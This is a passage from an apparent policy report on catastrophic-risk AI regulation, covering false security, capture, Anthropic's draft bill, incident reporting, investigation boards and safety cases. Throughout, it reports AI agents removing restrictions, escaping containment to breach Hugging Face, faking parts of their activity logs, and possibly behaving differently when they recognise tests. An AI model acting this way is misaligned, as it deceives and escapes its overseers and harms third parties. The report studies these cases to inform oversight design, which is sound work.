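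The incident rules cover less than the audit does. A loss of control that causes death or injury must be reported within 72 hours, which would include the hospital case. The Hugging Face breach physically hurt no one, so under a law like this OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if its agents had deceived the company in a way that demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Adam Thierer warned of a "false baseline of safety" when discussing the AI Kill Switch Act. He told Reason that regulation can create a lowest common denominator, which companies meet without going further, "as opposed to competing on safety". On his account, a rule could reduce safety even if every company obeyed it sincerely, because some companies would have done more without it.

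In Illinois the mechanism would differ slightly because each company writes its own framework. A company that promises 2,000 difficult tests and runs only 1,500 has to explain the shortfall and risks a penalty of up to \$1 million. It could avoid that risk by promising 200 easy tests instead, so cautious lawyers will recommend modest promises. But the penalty is tiny for companies of this size, and a developer that weakens its framework has to publish its reasons within 30 days.

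Thierer's argument also assumes that companies compete on safety without regulation. Sometimes they go beyond what the law requires, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. A fair test of his prediction would be whether companies still make such decisions after 2028, when they can point to a clean audit instead.

### How people could become less careful

A *false sense of security* is a belief that risk has fallen further than it has. If a rule reduces the chance of a catastrophe from 10 percent to 9.5 percent and legislators think it is now 5 percent, they underestimate the risk by 4.5 percentage points. Someone who knows that the rule did little has no false sense of security. Even a good rule can create one if people overestimate how much it helps.

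Legislators who make this mistake may move on to other subjects. Suppose a further law would halve the remaining risk. It would remove 4.75 percentage points, but these legislators would expect it to remove only 2.5, so they would see about half its value. With thirty other bills waiting, they could leave it off the calendar for that reason. The evidence that this happens is mostly testimony from interested parties, such as opponents of Britain's breed ban.

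The public may also stop pressing for more regulation. Gerchick and colleagues report that when Local Law 144 took effect, some news outlets described it as making companies prove that their software "isn't sexist or racist". The law required no such proof, so the coverage gave readers good reason to feel safer than they were. Later press coverage called the law a failure, but that correction depended on researchers spending hundreds of hours looking for missing audits. A similar search could not show whether the chance of catastrophe was 9.5 percent or 5 percent.

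Developers may also take more risk because they think a rule has made them safer. Economists call this risk compensation. In 1975 Sam Peltzman argued that safety devices required in American cars had not reduced road deaths, because drivers responded by driving less carefully. His data over time suggested that the devices had saved some people inside cars but led to more pedestrian deaths. Later work has given the idea less support. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav, who studied American seat belt laws in 2003, found that wearing seat belts reduced deaths overall, though by less than the government had estimated, and found no significant sign that belted drivers were more careless.

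So people do not reliably cancel out a safety measure. A misdirected rule is a harder case than a seat belt, however, because people respond to the protection they think they have. Suppose that drivers and developers both give back a fifth of the safety they believe they have gained. A seat belt that really halves the risk takes it from 100 to 50, and careless driving raises it to 60. If a rule on AI takes the risk from 100 to 95 but developers believe it is now 50, the same response adds 10 and leaves the risk at 105. Modest compensation that would hardly matter for a seat belt is then enough to make the rule harmful. (These figures are invented, and nobody has measured how AI developers respond to safety laws in this way.)

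Developers might be harder to fool than drivers, since they know what their own tests involve. But the executives who make the decisions often don't have their engineers' knowledge of the tests, and a chief executive may see only one line reporting substantial compliance. Customers could also take more risks because they feel safer. A hospital director who reads that a developer has passed its annual audit might let the developer's agent change access rules, a permission she would otherwise have kept for her own staff.

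Surviving a disaster can also make people less careful. In experiments published in 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked students and NASA staff to rate a manager whose space mission had succeeded, failed or escaped failure only by luck. People rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one. In further experiments, people who learned of a near miss made riskier choices than people who hadn't. The danger felt smaller to them, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of its probability.

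A mid-sized AI disaster is a sort of near miss for everyone who was worried about human extinction, though not for its victims. AI went badly wrong and society coped, which makes it easy to believe that the danger has passed, and even easier if a law follows.

A 2012 study by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, which covered hurricanes and deepwater oil drilling among other hazards, however, found that people became less careful if they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more careful if they saw it as one that almost happened. The description therefore matters. An official announcing the hospital ban could truthfully say that agents are now out of hospitals and patients are safe, or that the same agents are still running in banks and nobody has changed how they learn.

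In most of these experiments, individuals made hypothetical decisions. Company managers deal with insurers, lawyers and colleagues who disagree with one another, and may think about a decision for months. The research gives us reason to expect some false security after a disaster, but we can't use it to predict how much.

### When a flawed rule makes things worse

A simple model helps to separate the things people disagree about. It is only illustrative, and its letters have new meanings. Let $R$ be the catastrophic risk if legislators never act, $q$ the chance that they eventually pass an adequate law, and $d$ the share of the risk that the adequate law would remove. If they pass no rule straight after the disaster, the expected risk is

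$$R(1-qd).$$

Now suppose they pass a flawed rule. It reaches a share $s$ of the risk and removes a fraction $e$ of the part it reaches. It also changes the chance of an adequate later law from $q$ to $q'$. The expected risk is then

$$R(1-se)(1-q'd).$$

Compliance theater makes $e$ smaller, and a false sense of security among legislators or the public makes $q'$ smaller.

Take a risk of 10 percent, a rule that reaches a tenth of it and removes half of what it reaches, and a later law that would halve the remaining risk and has a 40 percent chance of passing. Without the flawed rule, the expected risk is 8.0 percent. With the rule, it is 8.08 percent if the chance of the later law falls to 30 percent, and 7.13 percent if that chance rises to 50 percent. The rule does neither good nor harm when

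$$q'=\frac{qd-se}{d(1-se)},$$

which is about 0.316 here. So if the flawed rule costs the better law a little more than 8 percentage points of its chance of passing, everyone would have been safer without the rule.

The hospital ban reaches almost none of the catastrophic risk, so $se$ is close to zero. Even a small fall in $q'$ therefore makes the ban harmful, while any rise makes it useful. A rule on biology is different for someone who thinks that biological attacks make up 60 percent of catastrophic risk. If the rule halves that part, the expected risk is 7.0 percent even if the rule makes a better law impossible, compared with 8.0 percent without the rule. That person can vote for the rule without worrying much about its effect on later laws.

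The flawed rule is also easier to justify if an adequate law is unlikely to pass anyway. If an adequate law has only a 5 percent chance, the flawed rule can do little harm by displacing it. With the other numbers unchanged, the risk is 9.75 percent without the flawed rule and at most 9.5 percent with it. People who think an adequate law is fairly likely have the most reason to worry about a flawed one.

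The formula doesn't account for developers who take more risk because of the early rule. If the chance of a later law stayed at 40 percent, an increase of just over 5 percent in the remaining risk would cancel the early rule's benefit. The formula also assumes that a later law removes the same share of whatever risk is left. If the later law would have covered biology as well, it would have achieved part of the early rule's risk reduction anyway.

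### Does a weak law lead to a better one?

Some people who worry about catastrophic AI risk support flawed laws because they expect these laws to raise $q'$. On this view, a first law gets politicians used to treating AI as an industry that needs supervision. It also pays for staff who learn how the companies work, collects new data and gives legislators a text to amend later. The inspectorate that might grow out of the hospital ban would be an example. Those who fear misdirected rules can accept all of this and still expect $q'$ to fall, because they think relief and fatigue after the first law will outweigh the learning.

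The best recent support for the first-step argument is SB 315, an Illinois law that copied earlier laws in California and New York and added audits. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the three laws have nearly identical definitions, requirements and means of enforcement. American rules on risky virus research also improved on a narrow first attempt.

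However, Illinois had no weaker law of its own on frontier models. California and New York did, and neither law requires an audit. This roughly fits the idea that a first law satisfies the legislature that passes it but helps other legislatures pass stronger ones. It's too early to put much weight on this, since California's law took effect only in January 2026 and New York's takes effect a year later. But a national law might satisfy Congress without bringing the benefit, because the country has no second national legislature to copy and improve it.

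A law can also become weaker when it is copied. Connecticut's new law on automated hiring tools, which takes effect in October 2027, draws on Local Law 144 but replaces the bias audits with notices to applicants, as National Law Review explains. This might mean that the audits had lost credibility. But Connecticut also barred employers from blaming the tool as a defense against discrimination claims, which may protect applicants better than a superficial audit would.

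New York City is now building the enforcement capacity that Local Law 144 lacked. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports plans for 71 new positions at the 450-person department that enforces the law, and a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. The department had also promised to carry out most of the comptroller's recommendations. If its officials start examining audits properly, a law that critics had dismissed could become useful without any change to its text.

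The expansion is encouraging, but the law probably didn't cause it. WilmerHale attributes it to a new mayor and a commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement, whose early priorities also include pricing, subscriptions and workers' pay. They might have hired the same 36 people without Local Law 144, although the law did give them something to enforce.

None of these cases reveals $q'$, because nobody can see what the same legislature would have done without its first law. A careful comparison of many states might detect a large effect, but it would probably miss a change of 8 percentage points, which is enough to reverse the conclusion in the example. People will therefore have to decide how to vote on flawed bills without knowing $q'$.

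They should at least consider time, which the model does not include. The city began enforcing its law in July 2023 and announced its data division in September 2026. Three years is not long to wait for better enforcement of a hiring law, because rejected applicants can still benefit from it later. But a first law on catastrophic risk helps in this way only if the second one comes before the catastrophe.

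## Whether large AI companies would shape the rules

A first law can also be weak because the companies it covers helped write it. Regulatory capture is the shaping of rules or regulators to serve the regulated companies instead of the public. Capture would support premise 4, that new rules weaken or displace better ones, because a company that helps write a weak federal law can ask Congress to override stricter state laws in the same bill.

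### Three forms of capture

Suppose the hospital developer offers to help the legislature a week after the deaths and proposes that only companies with a \$40 million certification program may sell agents to hospitals. It already has such a program, but its four smaller rivals don't. The economist George Stigler made this form of capture famous in 1971, when he argued that industries often seek regulation and get it designed for their own benefit, such as by keeping out competitors. US airlines were a good example at the time, because the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a new major airline since 1938.

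The developer could instead weaken the rule for every company, including its rivals. A law that required "reasonable tests" but let each developer choose its own would not burden any of them.

Capture can also happen after a strict law passes. The new inspectorate might hire most of its staff from the developer, because few other people understand agents. Five years later, the inspectors might think about agents much as the developer does, and argue that a proposal to examine training scores is impractical. This could happen without any bribery, and their objection might be correct.

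A crisis makes it easier for large AI companies to shape the rules in three ways. Lawmakers in a hurry have little time to ask small companies what a certification program would cost them. Legislative aides with little time and no engineers will welcome competent draft text, and whoever supplies it sets the starting point for negotiations. A new agency that has to open quickly will hire people who already know the technology, and they may come from the large companies. But a disaster also reduces trust in these companies, so lawmakers may be less willing to take their advice even when they need their expertise more.

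Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed American AI policy experts about how companies shape AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favored some goals over others. They were less concerned about the barriers to competition that Stigler described. The channel they named most often was agenda-setting, or influence over which questions policymakers take up. The study collected opinions and did not measure whether companies had changed any law.

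It also predates much of the companies' current activity. Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). By June, Anthropic and OpenAI had both published frameworks for federal law, and Anthropic then turned its framework into a bill.

### Anthropic's draft bill

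On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the bill would require developers of the most advanced models to adopt safety frameworks, publish reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would register with the department and periodically assess each company, which could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours.

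Anthropic's draft AI safety bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than \$1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Only the Commerce Department could seek to block a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The draft would bar every other federal agency and official from suspending a model's development, release or internal use.

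The bill would also override state and local rules on public risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. State laws on child safety and civil rights would stay in force, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

The draft names loss of control as one of its three risks, applies in every industry and covers internal use, so it is not misdirected in the way the hospital ban is. Mother Jones objects that it leaves out harms such as AI-powered fraud, which is fair but has little to do with catastrophic risk. Anyone arguing that the draft is misdirected therefore has to point to its thresholds and procedure.

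The thresholds, which attracted most of the headlines, match those for an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act. They also concern what might happen, so a judge could block a model after a harmless escape if the next escape might kill 51 people. The word "imminent" is a bigger obstacle. If the hospital developer's training score makes each generation of agents slightly more inclined to get around restrictions, officials may be unable to say that a catastrophe is close until an agent can cause one, and by then a court order might be too late.

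The court procedure adds to the difficulty. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complains that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model alone.

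The standard of proof matters because a catastrophe can be worth preventing even when it is unlikely. Suppose, with invented figures, that blocking a model would cost \$20 billion and prevent a catastrophe that would cost \$10 trillion. If the government weighed costs against risk, as in the FRONTIER Act's test of adequate precautions, it should block the model once the probability of catastrophe exceeded 0.2 percent. A judge who took "imminent risk" to mean that a catastrophe was more likely than not would require a probability above 50 percent, which is 250 times as high. The draft may not require that reading, since a risk can be imminent without being probable, but the department would have to convince the court.

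### The dispute over the draft

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, attacked the draft the next day. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he called it similar to the FRONTIER Act but with stronger preemption, stronger transparency provisions and weaker enforcement. He suspected that Anthropic worried more about enforcement against itself than about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone. He admitted that he had not had time to read the bill and was relying on people who had.

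Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded to four criticisms, and Mowshowitz answered him in a second post.

Cimino said that Congress should override state AI safety laws only narrowly, and only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. He said Anthropic would revise the wording to clarify that states keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating a company's capacity to shut down a model. He added that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass a law that doesn't limit regulation elsewhere. Mowshowitz replied that the draft was not a very strong standard.

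Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, argued that the draft was weaker than Anthropic's June framework, and in places weaker than existing state laws. In that framework, Anthropic said that Congress should not preempt state law unless the federal rules at least matched the framework's strongest measures. If Bores is right, the draft fails Anthropic's own condition for preemption.

Cimino compared the proposed court order to block AI models to emergency powers over dangerous workplaces and chemicals. He wanted courts to act quickly but also to guard against abuse of a substantial power. Mowshowitz answered that mistakes about workplaces are less likely to be permanent than mistakes about AI models, and that even in workplace cases, a judge can issue a temporary order without notifying the employer first. He wanted the government to take a dangerous model offline first and argue afterwards.

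Cimino said the thresholds came from California law and did not protect companies from liability, but he conceded that it was probably time to reconsider them. Mowshowitz pointed to the Hugging Face breach, which fell far below the thresholds but which he thought any reasonable person would want reported. The breach is a stronger objection to the blocking power than to the reporting rules because, according to Cimino, the draft separately requires a report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems, as OpenAI's agents did.

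**Updates since the summer.** Cimino mentioned that reporting rule and the power to halt internal use, and said Anthropic was working on requirements for evaluators. Mowshowitz accepted that the power to halt internal use was a big improvement on earlier rules, but he thought the draft was still weaker overall than the FRONTIER Act. He saw no reason to accept a compromise from the summer when political support for safety rules had grown since then.

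The draft's worst problem seems to be how it treats evaluators. They could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, predicted that they would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. States could not fill the gap because the draft would override their rules on outside audits, so only another act of Congress could fix it.

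### Fear of the president

Bullock also gave Anthropic some credit. He called the bill "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading developers had offered. He pointed out that someone who takes safety seriously might still want to limit rulemaking and emergency shutdown powers, because a president could easily abuse them against a company he disliked.

Anthropic has reason to worry about this. The administration banned it from the Pentagon in February and, in June, forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. A LawAI commentary described the June decision as the abrupt creation of a de facto licensing system. A company that wants judges to check the president's power over it is protecting its revenue, but many people with no stake in Anthropic would want that check too.

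Fear of the president explains the court procedure better than it explains the rest of the draft. Hashim says the draft would stop state courts from suspending a dangerous model, and fear of the president is no reason to do that. It is also a weak reason to let evaluators certify themselves, since Congress could assign licensing to a body the president doesn't control.

Anthropic's public position then changed. Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on November 30, about six weeks after the leak. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he now wants government agencies or licensed outsiders to do the testing, and federal law to set minimum requirements that states can exceed. Companies that follow the rules would still be liable for harm. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that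 he also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

These proposals address the main complaints about evaluators and preemption. Anthropic may have been responding to the backlash or to the November elections, which gave control of Congress to a party more interested in regulation. It may also have been developing some of the ideas already, since Cimino had said in October that the company was still working out how to turn Amodei's thoughts on pacing into policy. But an essay does not determine what officials would have to prove in court.

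The leak was useful because outsiders could not criticize the evaluator rules until Politico published them. A weak clause is more likely to survive if only the company and a few congressional offices have read it.

### OpenAI and the California bills

OpenAI publicly called for mandatory national safety rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, urged Congress to pass them before it adjourned. He wanted developers to monitor their models for misaligned behavior and to notify any organization whose security a model had breached. The notification rule responds directly to what people saw in July, while the monitoring rule goes further because it would apply before an agent had attacked anybody.

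Lehane argues for moving quickly, saying that no first step will be perfect and that waiting is now the greater risk. That may be true, but a company's draft also gets the least scrutiny when lawmakers hurry. Mowshowitz had warned that supporters of preemption would use the last weeks of the old Congress to trade important state laws for some transparency and little enforcement.

The essay also endorsed four California bills that had passed the legislature and were on their way to Governor Newsom. SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organizations qualified to assess AI risks. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and would set rules on their independence, transparency and accountability. The other two concerned chatbots for young people and the screening of synthetic DNA orders.

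Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 looks like a rule that a company weakened for its own benefit. They address the evaluator problem that Anthropic's draft left open, and a federal law with that draft's preemption clause might have displaced them for the most advanced developers. OpenAI's support came late but could still matter, because Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 after the legislature passed it.

However, OpenAI may not want such state laws to last. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes the company's June blueprint as a plan to write state safety laws into federal law and then preempt the states. Lehane's essay describes the first half of this plan but does not mention preemption, although it says common rules should not be frozen in place.

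Critics are also suspicious of OpenAI because of its record. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI’s new industrial policy for the intelligence age is a policymercial* accuses the company of helping to defeat ideas in California that it later proposed itself, and reports that it lobbied to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act. In Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, Calvin criticizes a campaign by the political group Leading the Future against Bores and alleges that OpenAI tried to intimidate supporters of SB 53, a California law. Calvin's organization was one of the alleged targets, so he is not a neutral witness.

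Lehane says that OpenAI reconsidered some bills because of the recent jump in capabilities. This is plausible, since OpenAI's own agents had just broken into Hugging Face. But the company might also give this explanation if opposing the bills had become too unpopular.

### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that requires even less of the companies than a weak law would. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce it in court. If Congress decided that the accord made a law unnecessary, the result would be no regulation at all, which is the outcome Wei's experts feared.

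That would not necessarily be the companies' doing. InfoCom reports that Amodei welcomed the accord but warned that a single company breaking its voluntary promises could endanger the public. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Amodei also warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves. OpenAI, another signatory, had asked for mandatory rules three weeks earlier. Trump has said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He can't simply have adopted the industry's view on this question, because two of its leading companies were asking for more regulation than he wanted.

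### Would the rules keep competitors out?

The size thresholds in these proposals are good evidence against Stigler's form of capture. Anthropic's June framework covers only developers that build very large models and have either annual AI revenue above \$500 million or an annual AI research budget above \$1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes a \$500 million revenue threshold in the June draft of the House bill. Lehane also wants to exempt startups, small developers and researchers who are far from the frontier.

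A company just above the line would still spend a larger share of its revenue on compliance than its largest rivals. If compliance costs \$10 million a year, a developer with \$500 million in revenue would spend 2 percent of it, while one with \$50 billion would spend 0.02 percent. A newcomer with no sales, which may be the competitor established companies fear most, would also be covered if it spent enough on research. But \$10 million would be at most 1 percent of its research budget, and that seems very unlikely to keep anyone out of an industry where training a model costs far more.

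Other proposals would restrict competition more directly. Amodei wants to stop shipments of AI chips to China, cut off Chinese access to data centers outside China and act against distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another's. He argues that a larger lead over China would give American companies room to develop their models more carefully. He may be right, but these measures would also hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. This concern applies less to OpenAI's essay in one respect, because in it the company opposes using safety rules to restrict open models, which compete with its own products on price.

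Exempting small companies does not stop the largest ones from weakening a rule. The exemption may even help them, since five companies can agree on a draft more easily than five hundred. Regulators who deal with the same five companies every week may also come to see AI as those companies do.

### Telling capture from agreement

A company's support for a rule is poor evidence of capture, because the public may want the same rule. Airlines and passengers, for example, both benefit from independent crash investigations. Many voters in November said that AI had influenced their choice, but exit pollsters did not ask them whether a judge should defer to the Commerce Department. Companies have the most freedom to shape clauses on details like this, so when the public broadly supports a bill, evidence of capture is most likely to be in its details.

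One useful test is whether a company's draft differs from independent proposals mostly in the company's favor. Anthropic's draft dropped the FRONTIER Act's licensing of evaluators and most of its rulemaking, and it would have stopped states from suspending models. Those changes would all help Anthropic. But Bullock thought the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act by giving auditors continuing employment and better access to information, and Hashim praised its provisions on security and containment failures. These provisions would burden Anthropic. Overall, the differences still seem to favor the company, though its fear of the president partly explains this.

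A company's behavior when a stricter bill could pass also helps show which rules it wants. If Anthropic wants what its November essay describes, it should support a bill with licensed evaluators and a federal minimum, even if the bill gives officials more power than it would like. OpenAI could show that it wants strong rules by opposing a federal law that would replace California's auditor rules with weaker ones.

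Trying to influence regulation is also different from capturing it. Anthropic's draft is not law, and critics got the company to promise changes within days of seeing it. A better example of capture would be a law that included a disputed clause as the company wrote it, even though independent experts had advised against the clause and voters had never heard of it.

Congress has not created a regulator for frontier AI, so it is too early to study whether regulators share the industry's view. Once one exists, researchers could record where its staff worked before, where they go afterwards and how often they rule against a former employer. They would also have to check whether the developer was right when an inspector agreed with it, because good evidence may have persuaded the inspector.

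## Rules that could reach the underlying cause

None of the bills that followed the Hugging Face breach deals directly with how developers train agents. However, Representative Ro Khanna told the San Francisco news site Mission Local in September 2026 that he wanted a federal institute to regulate reinforcement learning, a training method he called "the exact issue that caused" the incident. METR's investigation did not establish that reinforcement learning was the cause, and an inspector told to regulate it would not know what to forbid. The five designs below are less direct. Most would make developers look for causes and show somebody else what they find, so Congress would not have to name the cause in advance.

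### Reporting before anyone gets hurt

Suppose that in March, an agent in the hospital AI developer's lab removes a restriction, and an engineer notices and restores it within the hour. If the law required the developer to report the incident, officials could ask about the training score months before the hospital deaths.

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, lists four kinds:

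1. unauthorized access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than \$1 billion in property damage, from a single incident;
3. loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
4. a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

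New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same definition. An earlier version tied safety incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or \$1 billion in damage, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). Developers have 72 hours to report an incident in New York and 15 days in California (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

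Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that only SB 53's deception clause applies without confirmed harm. If a foreign government stole the weights of a company's most dangerous model, SB 53 would not require a report until the theft had injured somebody. The EU's AI Act also requires harm in most cases. The lab incident in March would be reportable only if the agent had deceived the developer, and perhaps not even then.

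The Hugging Face breach tested the deception clause. On August 10, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) had explained in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the clause might not apply, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, and because the intrusion did little harm and fell far short of mass death. Later in August, METR reported that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. That makes deception easier to argue, but a lawyer would still have to show that the breach demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk.

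Arnold and Llerena object that officials often need a report to find out whether an incident met these conditions. They would require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or expose a failure of safety or security. These reports could be short, and the narrow definition could apply to more burdensome disclosures.

Other fields already do some of this. Under the World Health Organization's rules, a country must report a single case of smallpox without waiting to see whether it spreads. Gomez and colleagues also cite EU financial rules that make firms count computer incidents with the same root cause as one. If the hospital developer had to do this, its agents' minor permission breaches in different industries would count as one large incident, and someone would have to record what they had in common.

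Wider reporting might have prevented the July breach, because OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. But a company can report only what it notices, and it may look less hard if each discovery brings trouble. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies have a reason to do poor risk assessments if their duty to report depends on the assessment and the law sets no minimum standard for it. They suggest setting minimum requirements and letting companies combine their reports anonymously. Anonymity would protect companies that look hard for problems, but it would also make it difficult to send an investigator to the right company.

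After the July breach, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's request that developers monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. This would rightly cover models before release. But it describes the July breach almost exactly, and it would not cover an agent that quietly took over OpenAI's own servers, because that would not harm a third party. OpenAI also asked for better protection against models that get around a company's internal security, which would help with that case.

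### An investigator the company does not choose

The public knows what it does about the breach because OpenAI let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, examine it. According to Mission Local, their investigation covered only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated the incident and fixed the problem. They did useful work within those limits, but a company that expected embarrassing findings could have refused to let them investigate.

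An investigation board could have legal powers to copy activity logs, test the model and interview staff. It would also need access to training records, since a score the developer had written caused the hospital deaths. In the United States, people suing over an air accident cannot use the investigation board's reports as evidence, which makes it easier for pilots and engineers to be frank. The Transportation Secretary must answer the board's recommendations within 90 days but may reject them. California's attorney general is investigating OpenAI, but employees have good reason to tell a prosecutor as little as possible.

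The board should be able to investigate an incident even if no one has died. Gomez and colleagues note that international aviation rules require investigations of near misses. Arnold and Llerena want to know, among other things, what prompts and incentives OpenAI gave its agents in the July incident, whether similar incidents had happened before, and how hard it was to escape from the test environment. The question about incentives is the most likely to lead investigators to a training score.

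However, the board would have trouble staying independent. To test whether a training score had caused a failure, it would probably need the developer's computers and engineers, and few outsiders could tell whether those engineers had set up the experiment fairly. The board could start with smaller models on its own machines and publish its methods so that researchers at rival companies could criticize them. Some investigations would still end without finding a cause, but those results would be worth publishing because they would stop the developer from claiming that an old password fully explained the failure.

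### Making the developer prove its case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A regulator can require one before a developer releases a model, uses it internally or continues training it. Britain made offshore oil operators write safety cases after a 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Operators had to identify the major hazards on each installation and show how they controlled them, although a rule about Piper Alpha's equipment would have been easier to write.

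The hospital developer might claim that its agent will not cause serious harm by getting around restrictions. It could support this by showing that the agent lacks the ability, that it can't reach anything important, or that its training has made it very unlikely to try. If the developer made the last argument, a reviewer would see the training score. The developer would have to make its case even if no one had proved the agent dangerous. Under Anthropic's draft bill, by contrast, the government would have to prove an imminent risk before a court could block a model.

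Putting the burden of proof on the developer makes a great difference when the evidence is poor. Let $p$ be the chance that an agent tries to escape during a task. The probability of seeing no attempts in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is no higher than $p$, a developer needs enough clean tests to bring this down to 0.05, so

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}.$$

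A developer would need about three million tests without a failure to support a claim of less than one attempt per million tasks. Running that many short tests is feasible, but the formula doesn't account for the possibility that an agent behaves differently on work that lasts for days, when it recognizes a test, or when it meets a cue from its training data.

An argument based on containment can also fail. Before July, OpenAI could have claimed that its agents had no internet access, but they got out through a previously unknown software flaw that a reviewer might easily have missed too.

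A strict regulator could reject every safety case for a powerful AI agent, which would amount to a ban. If the regulator is lenient, safety cases could become paperwork that meets the requirement without testing whether the agent is safe. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, even though its safety case had recently been completed. The official review found that the people who prepared the safety case had generally assumed the aircraft was safe because Nimrods had flown for thirty years. A safety case is more useful if reviewers get credit for finding flaws in it and the developer has to revise it whenever an incident contradicts a claim in it.

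### Duties on how a company manages risk

SB 53 has a similar but lighter requirement. Large developers must write, publish and follow a framework that covers ten subjects, including how they manage the risks of using their own models internally and of models that get around oversight. These risks are close to the underlying failure in July, but the law lets each company decide how to manage them.

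Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with twelve other writers, defends this division of labor. Companies have most of the expertise, so they design the precautions and disclose their evidence, and the government checks their claims. The report sees SB 53 as a first step that will produce evidence for later laws, and wants California to develop more capacity to evaluate models. (One of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, though both did their work on the report beforehand.)

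Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that SB 53 provides no systematic way to find out whether companies keep their commitments, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The chair of the California Assembly's privacy committee said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. Illinois has since added audits, which fill part of this gap.

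In *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (Stoica, 2026), a commentary in Fortune, the computer scientist Ion Stoica argues that regulators rely too much on tests before release. Nobody can foresee every task, tool and setting that a general system will encounter. He proposes an "AI Safety Management System", in which independent assessors would keep watching how systems behave in use. Obligations would grow with a system's impact and autonomy, and companies that disclosed incidents and fixed them quickly would get some legal protection.

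In aviation, a safety management system is a company's internal process for finding and reducing hazards. Stoica uses the term more for outside assessment combined with rules about harm. He wants the law to prohibit AI only from doing what would be illegal for a person. That would cover the attack on Hugging Face, since hacking is a crime, but much less of what happens inside a company, where an agent could spend eight months gaining control of its developer's servers before doing anything that looked like a crime.

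Stoica's comparison with human criminals also assumes that society survives the crime, because no court could punish the offender or compensate the victims after human extinction. He chairs Arena, a company that evaluates AI models, so he has a commercial interest in continuous assessment. But he is right that passing tests before release provides little evidence about a tool that didn't exist at the time, and he would keep those tests as a minimum.

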